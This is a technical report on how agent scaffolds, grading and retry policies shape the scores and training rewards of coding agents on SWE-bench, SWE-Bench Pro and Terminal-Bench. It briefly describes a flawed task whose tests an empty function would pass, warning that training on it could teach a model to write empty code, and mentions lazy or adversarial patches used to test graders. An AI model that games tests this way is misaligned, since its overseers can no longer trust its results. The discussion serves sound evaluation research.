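# How agent scaffolding affects the reliability of evaluation scores and training rewards for coding agents

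## How a coding agent's run becomes a score or a reward

A coding agent is a program that does software work, such as fixing a reported bug, by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on its replies. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test itself. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives the model instructions and tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, handles errors and eventually ends the run. Examples of scaffolds are Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and the open-source OpenHands.

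Many writers say "harness" for scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the words as near-synonyms. It also cautions that "harness" has a second meaning in benchmarks, where it is a program that runs a complete agent on a set of tasks. That kind of harness wraps the agent, whereas a scaffold wraps the model.

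To measure coding agents, researchers collect tasks into a benchmark and supply a grader, which is code that runs tests on the agent's result and returns pass or fail. AI companies publish the share of passes when they release a model, and developers can use the same passes and failures to train one. In both cases, the result reflects what the model and scaffold did together. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results per system, meaning a model, a scaffold and an effort setting (roughly, how much reasoning the model does before it acts). In this report, "system" also includes every other setting, such as time limits.

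### A bug fix, step by step

In an invented example, a Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that should turn the text "1h30m" into 5,400 seconds. It returns 3,600 because it reads only the first number and unit. A user reports the bug, and the report becomes the task.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the bug report, some general instructions and a description of each tool. The scaffold's author decides whether to include a list of the project's files or advice to reproduce a bug before fixing it. This prompt is the model's only input when it starts generating.

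The model's first reply is a command that searches the code for `parse_duration`. It can do this because the scaffold offers a command line. Another scaffold might offer a search tool with its own format, or no search at all. The search finds 300 lines, but the scaffold returns only the first 100 to the model. The function's definition is on line 180 of the results, so the model has to narrow the search and try again.

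The model finds the file and adds a loop that reads every pair of number and unit. Then it starts the project's whole test suite, which takes four minutes. By default, Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small scaffold that researchers use as a baseline, stops any command after 30 seconds, so the model receives an error instead of test results. The two larger scaffolds that Dan and colleagues compared it with have no such limit. Another scaffold could respond to the timeout by repeating the command with more time, adding a hint to the error message or ending the attempt.

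In this case the bare error goes back to the model, which then runs only the tests for durations. One fails because the new loop skips unrecognised characters, so the nonsense input "10q" now gives 0 instead of raising an error. The model adds a check, the tests pass, and it sends the agreed signal that it has finished. A simple scaffold stops at that signal, but others check the work first. Barbaste and colleagues list such "verify-on-stop guards" among the recurring designs in their sample. If the model had kept going, a cap on steps, time or cost would have ended the attempt, perhaps with the bug half fixed.

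The full record of the attempt (model outputs, tool calls, tool results) is its trajectory. The grader in this example uses only the changed code, not the trajectory. It adds hidden tests, which the agent is not supposed to see, and runs them. Suppose there are 43 tests, with three new ones for combined durations, including "2d4h", and 40 old ones for the function's other behaviour. The loop handles days as well as hours, so all 43 pass and the grader returns 1. A loop that recognised only hours and minutes would have failed one test and received 0.

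### What a scaffold consists of

The model wrote the fix, but the scaffold determined what the model saw, what it could do and what happened after the timeout. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes this in general terms by defining an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩. M is the model, and H has six parts: an interface for observations, a manager for the context (the text the model receives at each call), a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and progress, and a layer that verifies and restricts what the agent does.

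The source code shows most clearly how much these parts vary in practice. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the code of 13 open-source scaffolds, each at a fixed version, and describes them along twelve dimensions in three layers. The control layer covers the kind of loop, who drives it and how the code implements it. The tool and environment layer covers the tool set, the edit format, how tools become available, how the agent finds relevant code and how the commands it runs are isolated. The resource management layer covers the history of the attempt, how that history is shortened when it outgrows the model's context, memory between sessions and how work is divided among several models.

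Rombaut found five basic loop patterns:

- ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, in which the model picks an action, sees the result and picks the next. The bug fix above follows this pattern.
- Generate-test-repair, in which the scaffold runs checks on an edit and returns any failures to the model.
- Plan-execute, which separates planning from carrying out the plan.
- Multi-attempt retry.
- Tree search, which explores alternative actions from the same point.

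Eleven of the 13 scaffolds combine several of these. In seven, the main structure is a plain ReAct loop that ends when the model signals completion or a budget runs out.

Other scaffolds in Rombaut's sample would have handled the invented bug differently. Aider gives the model no tools to call. The user picks the files, and after each edit the scaffold runs the code checks and tests and prompts the model again with any errors. Agentless is a fixed pipeline of ten stages with no feedback between them, so the model could not have gone back to its loop after the failed test. The scaffold has the model generate candidate patches independently, 20 by default, and picks one by majority vote. Moatless Tools has 37 kinds of action and can run a Monte Carlo tree search, in which it scores partial attempts from −100 to +100 and returns to the promising ones.

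Rombaut did not test which scaffold design works best, arguing that benchmark scores reflect the combined effects of the scaffold, the model, the prompts and incidental settings such as cost caps. A more elaborate scaffold is not necessarily better. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code, scores in the same range as scaffolds a thousand times its size, although the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates.

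### How SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench grade a task

The most common task format comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each task is based on a real pull request, a proposed code change that the project accepted, and the agent starts from the code as it was before that change. The grader uses two lists of tests. Tests in FAIL_TO_PASS fail on the old code and must start passing. Tests in PASS_TO_PASS already pass and must keep passing, so that an agent cannot fix one thing by breaking another. In the invented example, the three new tests belong to the first list and the 40 old ones to the second. A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes.

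Both lists come from the original pull request. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that this ties the grade to one developer's way of dividing up the code. A patch that fixes the bug but names its functions differently can still fail. The format works best when the task description states every detail the tests rely on, and much of the later work on SWE-bench has tried to get closer to that.

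SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. *RealSWE* (2026) recounts that 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left the 500. OpenAI released the subset in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is contamination, meaning that models had learned from published tasks and solutions during training. The second is that many tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 80 of the 500 tasks that the developers' review had kept, had tests that reject correct solutions.

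OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Pro keeps the format but is a new collection, with longer tasks, more programming languages and human-written specifications. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, reports that the average reference solution is 107 lines across four files. The full set has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. By July 2026 Pro had similar problems, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. SWE-Bench Pro V2, from October 2026, is a repaired version of the public set. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of the 731 tasks and made task-specific repairs to 391 of the remaining 642. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, now solves 99.4% of the 642. Verified, Pro and V2 are three different sets of tasks, so a rise in score from one to the next may have nothing to do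 with the agent.

Terminal-Bench uses a looser format. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a task as a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. (Docker packages software so that it starts in the same state on any machine.) The tests check the agent's final result, which need not be a code change. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose first release had 74 tasks in seven domains, the result can be a database snapshot, a formal proof or a music score.

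Under Terminal-Bench 4.0's scheme for numbering later versions, everyone must rerun their agents if the instruction, the tools or the machine changes, because the trajectories might have come out differently. If only the grader changes, they just need to regrade the saved results.

Graders can have bugs too. An easy minimum check is that the reference solution passes and the untouched code fails. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark of 100 expert-written tasks, also includes extra patches for nearly half its tasks, some of them lazy or adversarial, that the grader must classify correctly. Its graders award partial credit, unlike SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule.

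### From one verdict to a score or a reward

Write *r* for the verdict on one attempt, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An evaluation averages it over *N* tasks:

pass rate = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*

Papers also call this score pass@1 when the agent gets one attempt per task. According to Epoch AI, Terminal-Bench scores are usually averaged over several runs of the full task set.

In training, the same *r* serves as an outcome reward. The model attempts a task, the grader returns 1 or 0, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the outputs in successful trajectories more likely and those in failed ones less likely. From the start, Terminal-Bench's developers hoped to "someday train agents" in the same environments.

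A wrong verdict affects evaluation and training differently. On V2, which has 642 tasks, one wrong verdict shifts the score by 0.16 percentage points. In training, the verdict applies to everything the model did in that trajectory. If the test suite in the invented example had timed out and the attempt had ended there with a 0, the update would have made the model a little less likely to run the tests, even though running them was sensible and the scaffold had set the 30-second cap.

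### Noise and bias

A verdict can mislead because of noise, which is variation in the result when the same system runs again on the same task. Models usually generate text partly at random, machines differ in speed, and some tests occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. If *p* is the probability that a system passes a given task and *N* is the number of tasks, its score varies between independent reruns with a standard deviation of √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*)) / *N*, where the sum runs over all tasks. For 100 tasks that the system passes half the time, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. If it always passes 50 of the tasks and always fails the other 50, the score is 50% every time.

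Real benchmarks lie somewhere in between, and the share of the variation that is noise is hard to establish. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks and split up the variance in outcomes. The task accounted for 32%, and 65% remained after they also removed the effects of model and scaffold. They describe this remainder as variation by task and run. But they counted only one attempt per task for each combination, so the remainder must also include any tendency of one model to do well on tasks where another does badly. Separating that tendency from run-to-run noise requires repeated runs of each combination on the same tasks.

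Bias is an error that stays the same across repeated runs. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent had to list applications on a Mac. The instruction was to keep names exactly as returned, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test checked for "Sample" and no configuration passed. Once the instruction included removing the ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved the task. Bias can also raise scores. In another task, which they discarded, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that stored nothing would pass. Such a task inflates a benchmark score slightly, but repeated training on it could teach the model to write empty functions.

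Running more attempts reduces noise in a score but not bias. It can even make a biased score look trustworthy, because the score comes out the same each time. Bias can also appear after a benchmark is released. By the time of Terminal-Bench 2.1, changes in external software had impaired nine tasks in version 2.0 that relied on it. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1% once these and other faults were fixed, though some of that gain may be ordinary variation between runs.

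### The model or the product

Whether something counts as bias depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A team that plans to use mini-SWE-agent unmodified wants failures caused by the 30-second cap to count, because its own agents will run into the cap. Someone measuring the model's capability would call the same failures measurement error. Both aims are reasonable, but a single leaderboard is rarely suitable for both.

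To compare models, evaluators usually hold the scaffold constant. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard, which Willison describes, runs the current models in one small scaffold. A shared scaffold can still be unfair because, as Gorinova and colleagues point out, a developer may have trained a model with particular tool conventions, so the same scaffold can suit one model and hamper another. Some evaluators therefore adjust the tools for different models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page mentions separate logic for giving tools to recent OpenAI models, and Pigott ran seven models on one platform but gave each its provider's native tool interface.

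A buyer choosing between finished tools cares about how each model performs in the scaffold it ships with. Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models that way, in Claude Code and Codex, and ran Gemini and the open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent. Their scores of 99.4% for Opus 5 and 94.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash are sound results for two systems, but the 4.5-point gap can't be attributed to the models alone because the scaffold also changed. On Terminal-Bench, Gorinova and colleagues found that entries for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranged from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the scaffold.

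Some tables mix the two questions in a way the headline number doesn't show. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard, for example, shows only the result with the best-scoring scaffold for each model version. This roughly measures what a model can do with a good scaffold, but it favours models that many teams have built scaffolds for, since the best of nine entries tends to beat the best of two even when the models are equally good.

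## Choosing the tools and context handling

A scaffold's designer has to choose which tools the model gets, how it must write its calls to them, whether to ask it for a plan, and what happens when the conversation outgrows the context window (the most text a model can take in at once). Researchers can measure the effect of each choice by changing only that part of the scaffold and keeping the model and tasks the same. In the experiments so far, the largest effects came from parts that determine whether an attempt lasts long enough to produce a fix. When most attempts already last that long, the same parts mainly change the cost.

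### Special tools or a bare shell

A model can do nearly all software work through a command-line shell, usually Bash. It can run a search command to find a function and write a short script to change a line. Many scaffolds also offer separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. These tools spare the model some awkward syntax and let the scaffold's author add checks, such as reporting syntax errors right after an edit. But their descriptions take up space in every prompt, and the model may need several calls to do what one shell script could.

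SWE-agent provided evidence for special tools in 2024. Guo and colleagues credit it with first showing empirically that the interface matters, and *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) puts its gain over a plain shell at 10.7 percentage points on SWE-bench. Models have since become much better at using a shell. Mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a shell, has passed 74% of SWE-bench Verified, so the 2024 figure is a poor guide to current models.

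Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent comparison in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a scaffold whose parts they could switch separately and ran four models in it: Nemotron-3 with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5. The standard version had a full set of tools, a planning step and a context window of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, with statistically significant differences from the standard version in bold.

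| Model | Standard | Bash only | No planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | **10.2%** | **13.6%** |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | **69.4%** | 67.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | **45.4%** | 69.0% |

Without the special tools, the smallest model solved fewer than half as many tasks. It kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only attempts ended after such a call, and the average attempt shrank from 71 turns to 15. The largest Nemotron did slightly better with bash alone, at about half the cost, apparently because it combined several operations into one command.

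The effect of limiting Mistral to bash depended on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a third of its bash-only attempts ended without editing a file, compared with about 1% with the full tools. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did 72% of its work through the shell, its pass rate was 44% with bash alone and 37% with the full tools, although with 89 tasks that difference could be due to chance. The bash-only version also lacked the automatic checks after edits and had different instructions, so these figures compare whole interfaces, not just sets of tools.

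For stronger models, the tools seem to matter much less. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex with three sets of tools: the default set, a shell with the editing tools removed, and a single tool that runs code. Each model attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks three times per set. In every case, pass rates differed by less than three points between sets. On SWE-bench, the single tool cut the cost of Codex by 20%, because the model combined several operations in one script. Claude Code cost 14% more with the single tool, but that difference could be due to chance.

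*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with some of its tools removed. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, the model solved 35 or 36 in each of three normal runs, 36 and 37 without the editing tools, and 34 without a shell, when it could not run any tests. With only 45 tasks, the study could have missed a moderate loss.

### Formats for edits

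An editing tool also needs a format for the change. The model can rewrite the whole file, quote the old text and supply its replacement (search and replace), or write a unified diff, the patch format Git uses, which locates changes by line number. An edit in any of these formats can fail even if the model has found the right fix.

Models are bad at working out line numbers. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that line-numbered diffs were far less accurate than complete rewrites, even when the source code included line numbers. Search and replace fails when the quoted text occurs more than once and the software replaces the wrong occurrence. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) isolated this weakness by generating edits mechanically from known correct answers. Across three collections, these edits produced the right file in 81% to 94% of cases, and the rest failed for this reason. A scaffold can prevent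 this by rejecting an ambiguous match and requiring a longer quotation.

*Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found that models edited code about equally well with whole-file rewrites and search and replace, and slightly worse with unified diffs. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) cites benchmarking by the Aider project, in which diff-style formats saved tokens but led to more edits that the software could not apply, especially from weaker models. Most of these experiments tested single edits. An agent that gets an error message can try again, so the edit format probably affects its pass rate less.

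### Tool calls that the software misses

The model writes a tool call as text, and a parser extracts the tool's name and arguments. The parser may belong to the scaffold or to the server that runs the model. If the model writes a call in an unexpected form, the parser treats it as an ordinary reply. Many scaffolds treat a reply without a tool call as a sign that the model has finished, so they end the attempt.

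In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, 64 attempts by one model ended this way. In 60 of them, the final reply was a tool call in a format that the serving software did not recognise. The model usually wrote its calls in a format that worked. The low scores stayed in the benchmark's results, with a note that they mainly reflect how well the model's format suited that version of the parser.

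Evaluators can easily mistake a parser bug for a weakness of the model. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews the trajectories of coding agents, found badly formed arguments in 20 of 21 reviews of the model Kimi K2.6. The cause was a parser bug at OpenRouter, the service the evaluators used to access the model.

Sometimes the model itself causes the errors. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared calls written as Python code with calls in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Newer models did at least as well with code as with JSON, but three GPT models, including GPT-4o, wrote the characters `\n` instead of line breaks, so every script longer than one line failed. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel tasks, found frequent formatting errors in models without built-in support for tool calls, and concluded that their scores reflect both task ability and the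 ability to follow the format. An evaluator can catch most of these problems by reading the last reply in a few dozen failed attempts before running the full benchmark.

### Shortening old tool results

Models have no memory between calls, so a scaffold normally resends the whole conversation each time. Search results, files and test logs accumulate until they fill the context window. The scaffold then has to end the attempt, unless it makes room by truncating or deleting old tool results or having a model summarise them.

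*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold. The control kept the full conversation and stopped when the context window was full. The treatment shortened old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It left the newest four results whole and kept only the beginning and end of earlier ones, with less text the older they were. It also warned the model when it repeated a failing command or kept reading without editing, and it corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands.

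The main test used 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 20,480-token window and a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. The average share of target tests (FAIL_TO_PASS) fixed rose from 28% to 49%, and the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Three other models also improved without retuning. The smallest gain was from 16 complete solutions to 25, and the largest was from 22 to 53.

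Most current models have much larger windows. When Lewis repeated the test with more room, the advantage shrank and then disappeared:

| Context window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved by treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

The same happened on SWE-Bench Pro, where the treatment more than doubled the number of solutions in a tight window and made no clear difference in a wide one. On FeatureBench, the average share of target tests fixed still rose with the treatment in a wide window, from 24% to 31%, but each configuration completely solved only five tasks.

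These results are good evidence that the treatment as a whole helps when space is short. They don't show how much of the gain came from shortening, because Lewis never tested it separately from the warnings and command corrections. Lewis also ran each configuration only once per task and developed the shortening rule partly on tasks from the same benchmarks. The treatment didn't make the model more efficient in the tight window. The treated model used twice as many turns as the control, largely because the control's attempts stopped early.

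Fan and colleagues isolated the effect of context handling by comparing no shortening with four shortening methods, in context windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over their models, shortening raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points in the smallest window, then by 15.9, 5.5 and 2.7 points as the window grew. Without shortening, 79% of attempts in the smallest window ended because the window was full, compared with 9% in the largest. No attempt with shortening ended that way. The trajectories showed that shortening let attempts run longer but otherwise barely changed what the models did.

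A scaffold that doesn't shorten the context can reverse a ranking of models. With the smallest context window, the 550B Nemotron solved 6.4% of tasks and the 30B version solved 9.4%. When the scaffold summarised old material, the 550B version solved 58.4% and the 30B version solved 23.8%.

The four methods differed little in pass rate. The cheapest method overall deleted old tool results first and asked for a summary only if the conversation was still too long. Two of the methods also let the models retrieve deleted results, but the models seldom did so, and the option didn't help them solve more tasks.

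Counting the attempts that overflow the context window can overstate how many tasks fail because of overflow. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten the conversation, and in one of Liu and Han's runs with it, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed a 131,000-token window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. Claude Code and OpenCode (an open-source scaffold) both shorten the conversation, but between them they solved only three of those 11, so the model would probably have failed most of them anyway.

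### Responses cut off at the output limit

A separate limit applies to the length of a single response. A model that reasons at length can reach this limit before writing its next tool call. The scaffold can then prompt the model to continue or let the attempt end.

Liu and Han found this problem when they ran Qwen3.8-27B on about 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model passed 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, but only 70.1% in OpenCode. Claude Code had cut-off responses in 52 attempts, but it nearly always prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended on a cut-off response. OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue, and 34 attempts ended on a cut-off response. Of those, 33 failed, mostly without any change to the code. In mini-SWE-agent, no response was cut off.

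Liu and Han tested whether this explains the gap. They took 73 tasks on which an OpenCode attempt had ended at the limit and ran each twice with the original limit of 32,000 tokens and twice with 131,000. Passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146. If the limit made no difference, a result at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.076). In a separate test on 41 tasks, they gave OpenCode Claude Code's message telling the model to continue. The average pass rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

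The deficit is probably real. It is larger than the about 5 points that a comparison on this many tasks can reliably detect, and an OpenCode setup without its search program also trailed by 6 to 7 points. Time limits can't explain the deficit, because no OpenCode attempt on these tasks ran out of time.

The tests do not establish that the output limit caused the deficit. The larger limit may have helped, but 13 extra passes over two runs is only six or seven tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set, and OpenCode was 35 to 41 tasks behind. This comparison is rough, since other tasks might hit the limit in another run. The 33 failures are also a poor measure of the limit's effect, because whether a response is too long varies from one attempt to the next. All 41 tasks in the second test had failed at first, yet unmodified OpenCode passed them 58.5% of the time when Liu and Han ran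 them again.

The result doesn't make OpenCode a bad scaffold in general, either. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks.

### Planning steps

Some scaffolds have the model write a plan before it acts. The scaffold that Fan and colleagues tested stored the plan, let the model update it and included the current version in each prompt.

In the table above, only the smallest model clearly solved more tasks with a plan (25.2%) than without one (13.6%). Without a plan, half of its attempts ended within five turns, and 69% of all its attempts ended without an edit. With a plan, the median attempt lasted 40 turns, and the share without an edit fell to 28%. The plan seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model from stopping early.

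Planning cut costs by about 30% for the 550B Nemotron and Mistral, mostly because the models spent less time rechecking finished fixes. Their pass rates were 2.0 and 0.4 points lower with planning, but Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so differences that small are not informative. They also tested only one way of asking for a plan.

### What changes between releases

A scaffold that updates automatically can change several of these parts in a week. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the cumulative effect of these changes across 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source scaffold. They ran every release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, throughout.

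Pass rates ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, but token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Prompts had become 8% longer, and attempts took 18% more turns. The scaffold resends the earlier conversation at every turn, so extra turns add many tokens.

Version 0.1.5 came out a day after 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results appeared to the model. The project's automated tests all passed without detecting the increase, because they checked whether the code worked and not how an agent behaved with it.

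A rise of a few points in pass rate after one update is weak evidence that the update helped. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in pass rate to the releases because their two runs agreed closely, but the runs still disagreed on about 12% of tasks. If a task has probability *p* of passing, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.06. With 100 attempts per release, noise alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.06 / 100), or roughly 2.5 points. Among 35 identical releases, the best and worst would typically differ by about 10 points. The observed range of 16 points suggests that some changes were real.

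The increase in token use is much clearer, and it is a good reason to pin the scaffold to one version during an evaluation. Liu and Han's test of a year-old Claude Code release also supports this. With Claude Opus 5, the old release solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, almost as many as the current release, for less than half the cost. Much of the saving came from the old release leaving the model's extended reasoning off by default.

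### A minimal common scaffold or each model's own

Besides treating every model the same, a small common scaffold has two practical advantages over the native scaffolds that developers ship with their models. Outsiders can read all of its code, and it is easier to keep stable. Codex, a native scaffold, averaged 12 releases a week in the period that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied.

Strong models appear to lose little in a minimal scaffold. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 36 or 37 in Claude Code. On 391 other tasks, it passed 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.1% in Claude Code, a gap that was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens in every prompt, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

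The loss is much larger for some models. Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified when it had only bash, while the largest Nemotron gained. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and none in Claude Code or OpenCode. Running each model in its native scaffold avoids some of these mismatches, but differences between the models' scores then also include the effects of their scaffolds.

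A minimal common scaffold is the better default for comparing models, provided that it shortens long conversations and continues cut-off responses. The evaluator should publish how many attempts ended on an unrecognised tool call, a full context window or a cut-off response. If one model has many more of these than the others, its score is a poor measure of its ability, and a second run in its native scaffold will show whether the common scaffold lowered its score. A team choosing a product should start with the native scaffold, at the exact version it plans to use.

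## Counting retries

Scaffolds and the people who run evaluations often give an agent more than one try. The agent may retry a single tool call, a fix that failed its tests, or the whole task. Papers call all of these "retries", although they affect a score in very different ways.

### What a pass@1 score may include

The single attempt behind a pass@1 score can contain many smaller tries.

| What happens again | Example | Does it belong in pass@1? |
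|---|---|---|
| A failed tool or model call | The server is overloaded, so the scaffold waits and sends the request again | Yes |
| The fix, after visible test output | The model runs the project's tests, sees a failure and edits its code | Yes, unless the output comes from the hidden tests |
| The whole task, with one result selected | The scaffold generates 20 patches and submits one | Yes, as the score of the 20-patch system, if it selects without the grader |
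| The whole task, after an infrastructure failure | The container crashes, so the evaluator starts again | Yes, if the grade plays no part in the decision |

Evaluations routinely retry failed calls. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a robustness test for agents, applied the same retry policy to every run, allowing up to three tries after a rate-limit or timeout error, with waits that started at 30 seconds and grew. A user of the finished product would also benefit from such a policy, so there is no reason to exclude it from the score.

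Revising code after a failed test is also ordinary work. In the `parse_duration` example, the agent ran tests, saw a failure and added a check, all within one attempt. If the failure message had come from the hidden tests, the score would no longer be pass@1, because the agent would have learned what those tests check.

Selection among several patches causes the most confusion. Agentless submits only the winner of its majority vote, so its result is a legitimate pass@1 score for Agentless. But a comparison with an agent that writes one patch should state how many patches Agentless generated and the cost.

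### The chance that at least one attempt passes

Suppose a system passes a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

P(at least one pass in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.30, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83%. The average of this chance over all tasks is called pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. Attempts are independent only if each one starts with a fresh environment and an empty history and receives no feedback from earlier attempts. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training for agents, sets out these conditions for its three attempts per task. It reports the share of tasks solved at least once as pass@3 and the average success rate of single attempts as pass@1.

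Evaluators don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The usual method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For each task, run *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the passes, *c*. Then compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and average over tasks. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

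Putting the observed pass rate, *c*/*n*, into the first formula instead gives too low a result on average. For example, if a system passes a task half the time, and *k* = 2 and *n* = 2, the true value is 75%. The estimator gives 100% when at least one run passes, which happens three times out of four, and 0% otherwise, so it averages 75%. Substituting *c*/*n* gives 0%, 75% or 100% for zero, one or two passes, which average 62.5% when weighted by their probabilities.

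Using one average *p* for the whole benchmark causes the opposite error. In a mathematics example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on about 27% of tries, averaged over 128 problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Calculating from each problem's measured rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Coding benchmarks have such tasks too. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 26 went unsolved by all 175 submitted systems in Iyengar's data.

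### Choosing an answer without the grader

Pass@k counts a task as solved if the grader accepts any of the *k* attempts. A system that has to submit one answer must pick a correct attempt without using the grader.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in Moatless Tools on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of easier tasks. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each, and 56% when a task counted as solved if any of 250 attempts succeeded. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. The tests that picked out the good patches came from the real fix, so a developer with a new bug wouldn't have them. Brown and colleagues treat coding as a field where automatic tests turn such coverage directly into performance, which is too generous for SWE-bench. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) more accurately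 describes this kind of figure as a measure of coverage and "not a deployable selection rule".

Two studies on SWE-bench Verified show how much of the coverage a real selector can recover. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) scored 16 patches per task against a task-specific rubric. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among three patches, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5.

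| Patches per task | Random choice | Selector's choice | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| 16 from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| 3 from different models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

For the two Qwen models, selection is clearly worthwhile, though it scores about 11 points lower than it would if it always picked a correct patch when there was one. The case for selection is much weaker with the three stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so two more attempts and a selector added 1.4 points, or seven tasks, which could easily be noise.

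A selector can also lower an agent's success rate. In Iyengar's data, a filter that rejected doubtful patches reduced an agent's success on SWE-bench Verified from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one attempt per task, because it rejected some correct patches and there were no other attempts to use instead.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Extra tries can also make a scaffold's design look better than it is. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that come with example tests. GPT-4 alone solved 89.6% for a total of $1.93. A simple loop tried each problem up to five times, with slightly more random output on later tries, and stopped once the example tests passed. It solved 93.2% for $2.45. LDB, an agent with an elaborate debugging procedure, solved 93.3% for $6.36. LATS, which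 searches a tree of possible solutions, solved 88.0% for $134.50.

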